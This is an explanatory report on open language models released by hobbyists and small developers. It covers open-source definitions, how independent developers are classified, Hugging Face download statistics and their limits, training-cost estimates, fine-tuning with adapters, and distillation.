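# Open language models from independent developers: how they are built, released, documented and tested for safety

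## What counts as an independent open model

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Large companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba build the best-known models, and some of these companies release models for the public to download. Anyone who downloads a model can alter it and publish the new version. Many hobbyists, volunteer groups and very small firms do this, and a few build their own models from scratch. They publish on the same websites as the large companies, and a visitor may have little more than an account name to tell the two kinds of model apart.

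### What a model file holds

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model then computes how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. It does this mostly by multiplying and adding. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and training sets them. "Parameters" is a slightly wider term that includes some other learned values, but most writers use the two words interchangeably.

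The file that a user downloads is essentially a long list of numbers, the model's parameters. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters and takes up less than 20 gigabytes, according to *Meta releases Muse Glimmer AI to challenge closed superintelligence models* (Shah, 2026). Meta stored each parameter in 4 bits, so the parameters alone take up about 15 gigabytes. At 16 bits each, they would take up 60 gigabytes, too much for the home graphics cards that Meta intended it to run on.

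A model's parameters are numbers that do nothing by themselves. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts the architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together), the parameters, and the code that runs them as parts of a model. The European Open Source AI Index, which compares how open different releases are, calls the weights "the most inscrutable component". People can't tell how a model behaves by reading its weights, so they generally have to run and test it.

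Training usually goes through three stages, which Linåker, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, describe in some detail:

- Pretraining sets the weights from scratch on an enormous body of text. It costs more than anything that follows, and it yields a model with a grasp of grammar and a range of knowledge.
- Instruction tuning continues the training on selected pairs of instructions and good responses, so that the model answers a request in the expected form.
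- Safety tuning trains the model to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful output. Developers often do this with people's ratings of its answers or with a written set of principles, and they may add filters around the model.

Linåker and colleagues group the last two stages as post-training and list safety evaluations among its outputs. A laboratory that follows this order tests the model at the end of post-training, just before release. All three stages adjust the same weights, so anyone who has the weights can train the model further and weaken the effects of its safety tuning.

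A derivative is a model that someone makes by altering an existing one, which is then its base model. (Researchers also use "base model" more narrowly, for a model fresh from pretraining.)

The phrase "AI engine" often appears in announcements but has no fixed meaning. Sometimes it means the model itself. In PocketGamer.biz's *Studio Atelico launches on-device AI engine for game developers*, it means software that runs language models, image generators and speech systems on a player's own device. Howso (2023) used "engine" for an open-source machine-learning framework that is not a language model. It works by instance-based learning, which compares new cases with stored ones. When the phrase appears, it is worth checking whether the download includes weights. Testing the software that runs a model for faults does not show what the model will write.

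Most of these files reach the public through a hub, a platform that hosts model files for download. Hugging Face is the main one, and GitHub and ModelScope serve the same purpose. In a letter quoted by Tech.eu, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says Hugging Face has 2.5 million public models and 13 million users. Each model there has a page with the account name, the files and space for a description, called the model card, which the account holder may leave blank.

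### Open weights and open source

Programmers call software open source when anyone may use it for any purpose and study, change and share its source code. This idea does not fit models well, because nobody writes their weights by hand, so in October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate Open Source AI Definition. It keeps these four freedoms and adds that people can exercise them only if they have the system in the form best suited to making changes.

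The definition requires the developer to publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It covers where all the data came from and how the developer selected and filtered it, and it lists the data that is public and the data that others can get from third parties, even for a fee. The same conditions apply to a whole system, a model or weights alone.

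| What the developer publishes | What a stranger can do with it | Open source under the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Run the model, train it further, pass it on if the licence allows | No |
| Weights and code | The same, and also see how the training ran, without knowing what went into it | No |
| Weights, code and data information | Build a substantially equivalent model, and look for the source of a fault in the data | Yes, if the terms grant all four freedoms |

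Several well-known models do not meet the condition in the last row. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists older models on which volunteers tested the definition. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed under different licence terms, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral lacked components, had incompatible terms, or both. The organisation adds that these results "are not certifications of any kind" and that it does not review individual systems, so the words "open source" on a model's page are the developer's own claim.

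A permissive licence is not enough to make a model open either. Half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla report have licences approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), but the OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that this does not mean they meet the OSI's definition of open source AI.

On a plain reading of the definition, a derivative of an open-weight model cannot be open source if the original laboratory has withheld its data, even if the derivative's maker publishes everything they have. Suppose a hobbyist trains such a model further on a thousand examples, then publishes the examples, the training script and the new weights. Most of what shaped those weights happened at the laboratory, and the hobbyist has no information about the laboratory's data to pass on.

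The definition also has no safety requirement. The Open Source Initiative treats responsible development as "a separate conversation", so a model could meet every condition even if no one had tested it for harmful behaviour.

Some critics of this definition want developers to release all training data, with no exceptions. The Open Source Initiative replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, since hospitals, for example, may train on patient records that they cannot lawfully share. Other critics think the definition requires too much. They argue that the weights are already the form best suited to making changes, because developers themselves usually modify a finished model by training its weights further. That is a fair description of how people adapt models, but it leaves out anyone who wants to trace a fault to its origin. Marcus writes in *Open-source is NOT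 the same as open-weight* that the recipient of an open-weight model can adapt it but cannot rebuild it.

Stasenko (2026), who runs the AI company Pleias, goes further in *The Commons we have not (yet) created*. She denies that open-source AI exists in the sense that open-source software does. In her view, every capable open-weight model, including OLMo, is a corporate release with a permissive licence. She also argues that weights have no equivalent of the GPL, the software licence that requires people who distribute a changed program to keep it open. The Initiative's definition permits such terms, but it is unclear whether they would be binding, because the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights.

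OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) says the definition "did not gain support". OpenUK prefers to grade each component of a release separately, and notes that people have moved from talking about open source to talking about open weights. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* also treats openness as a matter of degree, and adds that a model's risk depends on its safeguards, its moderation and where someone deploys it. A model file on a hub generally comes without these, so whoever downloads it must supply them.

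Mozilla staff examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the data recipe required by the stricter AI definition. The ten criteria printed beside the check come from the older definition for software, which has no item on training data. The finding still holds because the AI definition does include that requirement.

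Mozilla campaigns for open models, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Krikorian himself described the report as partly advocacy. That bias would more likely have led Mozilla to pass the sixteen releases than to fail them. The sample is a larger concern. Mozilla chose notable releases, so the result is weak evidence about small developers, and it does not mean that full releases no longer exist. In the report's introduction, Krikorian praises a Swiss public consortium for publishing a model's weights, data and training code, and Marcus names OLMo and Nvidia's Nemotron as similar cases. All of these come from institutions with far more computing power than a hobbyist has.

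### Who counts as independent

An independent developer is a person, a volunteer group or a very small firm that releases a model without a large laboratory's staff or review process. The terms "open-weight" and "open-source" do not indicate who made a model. Two questions are enough to classify most releases. The first is whether users can hold a person or body to account for the model, and whether that person or body could correct or withdraw it. The second is whether anyone besides the maker reviewed the model before publication and had the authority to block its release. The model's size does not affect the classification.

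A hobbyist's model is easy to classify as independent. For example, the Hugging Face user Naphula offers *Riemannian-Redshift-12B-v1*, a model with tags that point to Mistral, a French AI company, and to mergekit, a tool for combining the weights of several models. A single account made the model and is responsible for it. Any review that Mistral gave its own models came before the merge and did not cover the result.

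Volunteer groups are harder to classify once they grow. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server, which clearly met the definition. In 2023 it set up a non-profit institute with paid staff, so a legal body now answers for its models. How far community projects review their models is less certain. Linåker and colleagues describe another such project, Marin, in which contributors examine each other's changes in public before anyone adopts them. This catches mistakes in the training code, but reviewers need not ask what harm the finished model could do. EleutherAI's resources still mark it as independent of the large laboratories, but its accountability is closer to that of a research institute, and people can reasonably disagree about which matters more. BigScience is easier to exclude because its volunteers had far more support than an independent developer has. Its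 more than 1,000 contributors came from 250 organisations, Hugging Face coordinated them, and the French state subsidised the supercomputer.

Riemann Computing, a Michigan startup that raises money on the crowdfunding site Wefunder, passes the first test, but it is unclear whether it passes the second. Riemann Computing (2026) announced in November that it had built a model of 13.1 billion parameters called My Name is Riemann. The firm enlarged its own earlier model of 163 million parameters in stages, rather than starting from a large laboratory's weights. It worked at first on a laptop with an external graphics processor and later on a rented machine with eight graphics processors. The last stage used about 2.16 billion tokens, fewer than the model has parameters. On 1,000 held-out examples, the controller that the firm added in that stage raised token accuracy from 67.73% to 67.84%. The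 firm cautions against treating these figures as evidence of general ability.

A named company is therefore responsible for the model, but the evaluation reported in the announcement is the firm's own. *OpenPeerLLM* (Nassief, 2025), the page for the earlier model, lists Nassief as author, Riemann Computing as organisation, a publishing group as publisher and "Hugging Face Model Hub" as the journal. That last entry is not a sign of peer review, because the hub hosts what its users upload and does not referee it. Crowdfunding is not a substitute for outside review either, since investing in a company is different from testing its model. On this evidence, the firm is an independent developer.

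Account names can also mislead. OpenPeer AI, the firm's page on Hugging Face, is labelled "company", but its activity list shows a user called Mentors4EDU publishing the files. Conversely, a laboratory employee might post a model from a personal account. The release is independent if the employee built the model at home and the employer had no part in it, but it is a laboratory release if the employer's reviewers approved it. Outsiders often cannot tell which is true, and they may trust the model because the employer is well known, even if nobody there reviewed it. The model's status stays disputed until the author or the employer says who approved what.

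The last hard case is an anonymous user who trains nothing and only converts a laboratory's files, typically by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The converted file should count as an independent release, even if its maker hardly qualifies as the author of a model. Quantization changes the weights, so people are no longer running the file that the laboratory tested, and they don't know who changed it. An exact copy is still the laboratory's model, and anyone can confirm the match by comparing checksums.

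Sometimes the public cannot tell whether a file is a conversion. For example, *riven*, a 4-bit model uploaded to Hugging Face by the user m-ox, has an empty description and was downloaded once in the past month. The account may have shrunk a laboratory's model or trained its own.

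## How many independent models there are and how much they are used

Nobody has counted the independent models. The total number of public models on Hugging Face's hub, from all developers, rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, according to theCUBE Research. Hugging Face published its next report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), on 30 November. A Chinese news article about the report, IT之家's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026), gives the new total as more than 3 million.

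The same article mentions about 2 million new repositories in the first ten months of 2026. A repository is a set of files with its own page on the hub, and it can hold a model, a dataset or a small web application, so the total includes more than models. According to theCUBE, about 530,000 of the 1.26 million repositories added by August were models. AI World (2025), which publishes statistics on open models, attributes the faster growth since 2024 to easier tools and to small fine-tuned models, which more people can make.

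Most of the new models probably come from outside the large laboratories. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a report that Hugging Face published in August, says AMD and Nvidia released the most new models of any companies this year, with more than 200 each. A thousand companies publishing at that rate would account for less than half of the 530,000. The rest must come from individuals, universities and smaller organisations, but nobody has sorted them, and many are presumably coursework, test uploads or saved stages of a single training run.

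Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, is the most common starting point for derivatives. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in its March report. By August there were 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, according to a passage quoted by Constellation Research. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), another Chinese article on the November report, gives more than 170,000. That fits the August report's rate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day.

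TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* points out that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice what Hugging Face counted in August. Some of the difference may come from what people count as a derivative. Hugging Face's March figure rises from 113,000 to over 200,000 if it includes every model tagged with the name Qwen. Uploaders generally declare the base model themselves, so the count can miss an altered model whose page is blank. Companies and universities also fine-tune Qwen, so none of these numbers counts only independent releases.

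### Who gets the downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on use, based on Hugging Face's internal download logs. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, which gave the team access that outsiders lack, though the company also benefits if the community looks busy. The team has released its dataset, so others can check the analysis.

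The logs cover every week from June 2020 to August 2025. They count at most one download per user, per model, per day, which removes many repeated requests by the same program. The researchers then dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. This left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then on the hub, which had received 97.6% of all downloads. The analysis covers 2.2 billion downloads.

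The hub's records lack some facts about models, such as how a model's maker trained it or which model it came from. To fill these in, the researchers paid annotators to look up by hand every model that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in any of 265 weeks. Many models ranked there repeatedly, so there were only 2,875 different ones, which together had 49.6% of all downloads.

The study's best-known result is how downloads were divided among the publishers of the models. A version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* under review at a journal specifies that these shares come from the sample of 2,875 popular models.

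| Share of downloads in the sample | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published by unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Published by companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Published by community groups | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Models that generate images | 0.3% | 27.9% | 25.0% | 23.0% |
| Models that generate text | 21.0% | 11.0% | 12.5% | 20.3% |

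Unaffiliated users' share of downloads rose from about 17% to 39%, while companies' share fell from about 70% to 37%. The shares of universities and non-profits, which the table leaves out, held fairly steady. Unaffiliated users and community groups, which are mostly volunteer teams, together accounted for 48.3% of downloads in 2025.

These categories only roughly match the definition of an independent developer. A very small firm such as Riemann Computing counts as a company here, so its downloads would fall in the second row, while an academic or laboratory employee who posts from a personal account may count as an unaffiliated user, and nobody knows which error is larger.

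The 39% also depends on the sample. In a separate ranking, Longpre and colleagues started with all 851,000 models but counted only downloads of those created between August 2024 and August 2025. Unaffiliated users accounted for 33.8% of these downloads. International and online organisations, a group that includes many volunteer projects, accounted for another 23.8%.

### Whether the 39% holds for language models

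The study covers every kind of model on the hub, including ones that recognise speech, sort pictures or turn sentences into numbers for a search engine. Models that generate text received about a fifth of downloads in 2025. Unaffiliated users' overall share of 39% could in principle include all of those text models or none of them.

The timing suggests that image models contributed a lot to the rise. The users' share doubled between the first two columns of the table, while image generation went from almost nothing to more than a quarter of downloads and text generation fell by half. Longpre and colleagues connect this with the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that thousands of hobbyists adapted to particular artistic styles. When text generation recovered in 2025, the users' share fell by about one percentage point.

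The most popular individual accounts fit this explanation. Over the whole period, the top two were Bingsu, with 5.3% of downloads, and lllyasviel, with 4.7%. Bingsu's main upload is adetailer, a set of models that find faces and hands in a picture so that an image generator can redraw them. lllyasviel belongs to the creator of ControlNet, a well-known tool for steering image generators. In the most recent year, the leading individual account was alvdansen, which publishes style adapters for image generators.

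No published figure seems to give independent developers' share for language models alone. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) comes closest, because it studies only language models and looks at derivatives as well as downloads. But it covers only about 1,500 mainline models from developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which leaves out most of what hobbyists publish. Hugging Face's March report ranks individual users fourth among the sources of new trending models, but it groups all kinds of model together.

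Models from individual users probably account for less than 39% of language-model downloads. Among the ten most downloaded accounts of the recent year, the four that deal mainly in language models all belong to organisations. Two are the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek and Qwen, and two convert other people's models. This is weak evidence, because a top-ten list leaves out thousands of small accounts whose downloads might add up. Still, the 39% figure does not measure the share of language models that hobbyists make.

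### The accounts that convert and repackage

The most downloaded account of that recent year was lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. It publishes versions of other developers' language models for LM Studio, a program that runs them on a home computer. Another account, mlx-community, does the same for MLX, Apple's software for running models on its machines. A third, comfy, repackages image and video models for the program ComfyUI. Longpre and colleagues call these three accounts intermediaries and attribute over 22% of recent downloads to them.

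Independent developers mainly quantize models and convert them from one file format to another. Quantized models' share of downloads in the sample rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. The share for merged models, which hobbyists such as Naphula make, fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025.

The laboratories leave most of the work of converting their models to others. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format popular on home computers, of which Qwen published only 54. The August report also lists Unsloth, an account that offers quantized models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, as the third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google. Many Unsloth models are Qwen models that have already been altered once, so a hobbyist who modifies one produces a model two steps removed from the file that Alibaba released.

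A download from lmstudio-community can be credited to that account, which converted the model, or to the laboratory that developed it. Longpre and colleagues use both methods. Their ranking of accounts credits the uploader, while their charts of change over time trace each model to its earliest known ancestor and credit that ancestor's developer. Crediting the ancestor's developer is more useful for studying whose training shaped a model's behaviour, but the uploader matters more when studying who last changed the weights and who could correct a faulty file.

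Whether these accounts are independent in this report's sense is debatable. Individuals do much of the work at some of them, but LM Studio and ComfyUI are software products with organisations behind them. All three are organisation accounts, so their downloads are not part of the users' 39%. They reach more people than other small publishers do, so an error by lmstudio-community in a popular conversion could affect more people than a mistake in almost any hobbyist's own model.

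### How few models get used

Downloads are highly concentrated. theCUBE Research reports that 1.5% of repositories (roughly 44,000 of 2.96 million models) accounted for 99.2% of downloads in August 2026. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities*, a community article on Hugging Face, found that 50 accounts receive 80.22% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that concentration fell from 2022 as new developers joined, then rose again in 2025 when DeepSeek and Qwen took a larger share.

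Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads. In August, it reported 85.6%. Such a large increase in five months would be remarkable, and most of it is probably not real.

The March figure seems to come from Longpre and colleagues' data from August 2025. They excluded 1.03 million of 1.88 million models (55%) for having fewer than 200 downloads. The hub then added more than a million models in a year, and every new model starts with zero downloads. If all of the new models stayed below 200 downloads and the 851,000 models with at least 200 remained on the hub, the share below 200 would be 71%. Growth can therefore explain at most about half of the rise.

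If 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads, only about 426,000 had reached that number, half as many as a year earlier. But a model's lifetime total cannot go down. Longpre and colleagues' stricter counting doesn't explain the drop, because ignoring repeated downloads should have put more models below 200 downloads in their data. Makers may have deleted some of the missing models, but more than 400,000 deletions seems a lot for models that people had downloaded. The two analyses probably defined a download differently or started counting from different dates. Until Hugging Face explains the difference, it is safer to quote each figure with its source than to treat them as a trend. Both figures show that most models on the hub have hardly any users.

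The March report contains a clearer mistake. It attributes 49.6% of downloads to the 200 most downloaded models, but Longpre and colleagues found that percentage for the 2,875 models that had been in the top 200 in at least one week. The error appears to come from confusing the length of each weekly list with the size of the whole sample.

Nobody could thoroughly test 3 million models for safety, but testing the few tens of thousands that receive nearly all downloads is a much smaller job, and some of those generate no text. However, download counts are a poor guide to which models people use.

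### Why downloads are a weak measure of use

Hugging Face's public download counter records requests for certain files. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*, which summarises the company's documentation, explains that one person or automated tool can produce many downloads, and that fetching a whole repository can count twice. Software developers' automated tests often download a model again each time they run. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, which automatically fetches OPT-125M, a small, old model that few people still use.

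Public download totals are not comparable with those of Longpre and colleagues, who count one download per user per day and worked with 2.2 billion downloads over five years for all the models they studied. According to The AI Wire, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that prepares sentences for search, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026 but only 5,156 likes in total. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* reports Alibaba's claim that its models alone passed 3 billion in six months, though TNW notes that even Hugging Face's public counter accounts for only about three quarters of that figure.

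To limit the problem further, Longpre and colleagues exclude downloads of models more than a year old from their main charts, assuming that most requests for old models come from forgotten software. In the journal version, they repeated the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit. The renewed concentration in 2025 appears with either the one-year or the six-month limit. Without a limit, old search and image-recognition models dominate the results. The filter does not remove automatic requests for newer files, and some popular uploads by individuals look like supporting files that a program downloads automatically. Two in the all-time top ten are named "misc" and "dependencies". Part of the users' share may come from people who installed an image program and never chose those models.

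Estimates of download share also depend on which models and dates are counted. Longpre and colleagues put China's share at 17.1% for the year to August 2025, while Hugging Face's March report puts it at 41% for the past year. *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025) reports a higher figure because it counts only leading recent models. All three draw on the same hub. Independent developers' share could be just as sensitive to these choices, but only one team has measured it.

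Downloads can also understate use. Someone who downloads a model once can offer it to thousands of people through a website, and the hub would record a single download. Hugging Face's figures leave out private copies and models obtained elsewhere, such as from ModelScope, Alibaba's platform. Longpre and colleagues considered using traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, but found its selection of models and its user base too limited. A large share of people's conversations with independent models may not appear in any published statistics.

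A lifetime download total also doesn't show whether people still use a model. According to Hugging Face's March report, engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average and peaks soon after release. A model with 50,000 downloads could have had all its users in one month of 2024.

The historical data also exclude models that were deleted, renamed or made private on the hub before Longpre and colleagues collected the data. If a developer or the hub had already withdrawn a model because it produced harmful output, its downloads are missing from the study, although people who had saved the file could go on using it.

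## How one person or a small group makes a model

Pretraining costs so much that most independent developers alter existing weights instead. Some train the weights further, while others only average or round them. Hugging Face's hub records four kinds of link between a derived model and its base model: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantization (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, 2025). Developers also commonly train on another model's outputs, but the hub has no separate link for this.

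### Pretraining from scratch

A developer who pretrains a model starts with random weights and chooses the design, the training text and the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Almost everyone borrows the code and much of the text. Linåker and colleagues, who interviewed 17 developers of open models, report that the Beijing Academy of AI takes its training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the Pile, a collection that EleutherAI had already cleaned. Their interviewee at the academy thought that no team could still write all of its training code itself.

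The usual estimate of the computing that a training run needs is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An operation is one addition or multiplication. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token, with two in the forward pass and about four in the backward pass. In the forward pass, which predicts the next token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the program works out how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. This takes about twice as many operations because, at every layer, the program computes how the error depends on the weights and, separately, on the layer's inputs.

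Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes an estimated 1.2 × 10^20 operations. An Nvidia H100 running at about 40% of its peak speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would finish in about 83 hours. An H100 rents for about $3 an hour, according to *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), a public set of training code, so the run would cost about $250.

A common rule of thumb for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of computing is to train it on twenty tokens of text per parameter. A larger model then needs proportionally more text, so the computing required to train it grows with the square of its size.

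| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Hours on one processor | Rent at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 83 | $250 |
| 8 billion | 160 billion | 7.7 × 10^21 | 5,300 | $16,000 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 408,000 | $1.2 million |

Real projects often use far more processor time than this. Teuken-7B, a model that a German research consortium built for the official languages of the EU, took 800,000 processor hours, according to Linåker and colleagues. That is roughly 200 times what the rule gives for 7 billion parameters. Slower processors may explain part of the gap, but developers also tend to train small models on much more text than the rule suggests, because training happens once, while a larger model needs more computation every time someone runs it.

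The estimate also covers only one successful run, not failed attempts or preparing the text. An interviewee who works on SmolLM, Hugging Face's family of small models, described significant costs in finding the right mixture of text and the right settings.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote nanochat so that one person could go through the whole process of making a model. It trains the tokenizer, pretrains and fine-tunes the model, tests it and provides a chat page. At its release in October 2025, it had around 8,000 lines of code and could train a model able to hold a conversation in four hours on eight H100s, for about $100 (Willison, *nanochat*, 2025). By March 2026, Karpathy and a contributor had cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to about two hours, at a cost of $48. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI's own run took a week on 32 of Google's chips and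 cost about $43,000 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

This comparison uses an average over 22 evaluations, on which GPT-2 scores 0.2565 and the March version of nanochat 0.2571. GPT-2 is a very weak model by present standards, and Karpathy compares chatting with his version to talking to a kindergartner. The record time in *nanochat* fell from 3.04 hours in January to 2.02 in March, mostly because of a switch to a collection of text that Nvidia had prepared. A hobbyist who pretrains a model can therefore still depend heavily on a company's work.

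nanochat offers a check on the estimate. At twenty tokens per parameter, a version with 561 million parameters would need 3.8 × 10^19 operations, and Karpathy gives 4 × 10^19 for his short run. If that figure belongs to the original four-hour version, as seems likely, each processor sustained about 3.5 × 10^14 operations a second, slightly less than the worked example assumes. An older figure also agrees fairly well. In 2024 Karpathy put the cost of training 350 million parameters on 300 billion tokens at about $2,000, as Willison (2024) reported. The estimate gives about $1,300 at the current rent for an H100, and Karpathy was then working with older processors.

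A cheap training run can still produce an unusable model. HarleyCooper (2025) published *nanochat*, a 561-million-parameter model made with Karpathy's code, under a title that puts the cost at "about two fifty". According to an October 2025 status note, the model produces gibberish. HarleyCooper had edited the tokenizer files several times, so they no longer matched the weights, and could not find the originals. The weights only work with the tokenizer used in training, because a different one assigns the same numbers to different pieces of text.

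Riemann Computing faced a different limit, because it could afford to build a model with 13.1 billion parameters but probably not to train it fully. The last stage of training used 2.16 billion tokens. Even if that stage adjusted every parameter, it needed only about 1.7 × 10^20 operations, which eight processors of the kind in the example could finish in 15 hours. Training on 20 tokens per parameter would have required 262 billion tokens and about 74 days on the same processors.

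EleutherAI trained considerably larger models on computers provided by Google and the cloud company CoreWeave. The group set out to recreate GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had kept private, and released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022. By the same estimate, a 20-billion-parameter model takes about 33,000 processor hours, or $100,000 at current rental prices. Those models have since been superseded, but EleutherAI's software is still widely used. The group told Linåker and colleagues in an interview that dozens of organisations use its training library, GPT-NeoX, in production, and thousands use its LM Evaluation Harness, which runs models through standard tests. EleutherAI also puts a lot of work into compiling training text whose copyright status it has checked.

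RWKV began with a single developer, Bo Peng, who wanted a language model that needs less memory for long texts. It carries forward a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of keeping a record of every one, as most models do. By 2025 the project had moved to the LF AI & Data Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so it no longer depends on one person's account.

Volunteers who can get time on a supercomputer sometimes start from an existing model instead of pretraining their own. Cyfronet, a Polish supercomputing centre, approached the SpeakLeash Foundation when it was building a new machine, Helios, and needed heavy workloads to test it. SpeakLeash used the opportunity to train Bielik, a family of Polish models. It started from the weights of Mistral 7B because it could get good Polish by training them further.

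### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and keeps its design and tokenizer, so the new model inherits its grammar, knowledge and habits. The developer supplies examples of the behaviour they want, and training adjusts the weights until the model's answers resemble the examples.

This takes little computing. Suppose a hobbyist trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, going through them three times. That is 15 million tokens, which by the same estimate takes 7.2 × 10^17 operations, or half an hour on the processor in the earlier example.

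Memory is the bigger obstacle. A common training method needs about 16 bytes for each parameter, because the program stores the parameter's value at two levels of precision, the change calculated from the latest examples, and two running averages that smooth those changes. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 128 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and a good home graphics card has far less.

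Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, avoid most of this. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix W, a rectangular table of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in W. With an adapter, W stays fixed and training adjusts two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The layer then uses:

W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 weights, so training adjusts 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many as W holds.

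A rank-16 adapter can alter the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions, because every row of BA is a mixture of the same 16 rows of A. Developers usually fill B with zeros at the start, so BA is also zero and the model behaves exactly like its base until training changes it.

The program needs the extra 14 bytes or so per weight only for the adapter, but it still has to hold the base model in memory. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. QLoRA, a later version of the method, stores the fixed weights in 4 bits each, so a model of this size can be trained on many home graphics cards. Tim Dettmers, who invented QLoRA, helped add it to EleutherAI's training library.

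After training, the developer can keep the adapter as a small separate file or calculate W + BA once and save a complete model. An adapter file is useless without the base model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a rank-16 adapter typically holds a few tens of millions of weights, so it takes up less than about 100 megabytes.

A small adapter works better for changing a model's tone or format than for adding a large body of new knowledge. To add a new language, developers usually train on more text and change more of the weights. Masakhane, a volunteer network for African languages, took part in Lugha-Llama, a project that adapted Meta's Llama to 20 African languages. A Masakhane representative told Linåker and colleagues that the adapted model scored higher than the original on Global MMLU, a multilingual test of knowledge.

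The choice of base model affects how efficiently the new model writes in a given language, because the tokenizer usually comes with the base model. A tokenizer that suits the language poorly splits each word into many pieces, so the model needs more steps to write the same sentence. AI Singapore found that Google's Gemma had a better tokenizer and better data for Southeast Asian languages, but that more software worked with Llama, so it used both.

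Good training examples can cost more than the training run. An interviewee at the National Library of Norway said that even 500 or 1,000 examples take many hours to prepare, and that organisations often keep them private for this reason. Many developers therefore use a public set. Within three months of the Beijing Academy of AI releasing one called Infinity Instruct, outside developers had used it to train more than 130 models. A fault in such a set can pass into models from unconnected developers, even if they started from different base models.

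### Training on another model's outputs

Developers can also have a stronger model produce the training examples. In distillation, a smaller model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student may start with random weights or with those of an existing base model. Either way, it learns some of the teacher's behaviour without copying the teacher's weights.

The classic method trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Suppose that after "The capital of Peru is" the teacher gives "Lima" a probability of 0.90, "a" 0.06 and "Cusco" 0.04. Ordinary training text would show only that the next word was "Lima", while the probabilities also show that "Cusco" is a more plausible mistake than almost any other word. For each possible token, the program multiplies the teacher's probability by the negative logarithm of the student's, then adds up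 the results. Training lowers this sum, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree.

This requires access to the teacher's probabilities and is easiest when both models use the same tokenizer. Someone who can only chat with the teacher can save its answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. Each answer carries less information than the probabilities would, but this second method works with any model that produces text, including one whose weights are private.

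A hobbyist called WollyMonjac made a very small model, Tiny-2.1, in November 2026. It has 367,000 parameters and runs on 1990s computers under the DOS operating system, according to Centrum.cz's *S pomocí Claude udělal chatbota, který se vejde na disketu*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 generated the training data, about 3,500 facts and simple tasks in various wordings. WollyMonjac reports that the model answers about 90% of questions correctly when the wording resembles the training data. On 780 test questions with new wording, it got 61% right. The model evidently learned many of the phrasings along with the facts, so a test that reused familiar wording would have greatly overstated its ability.

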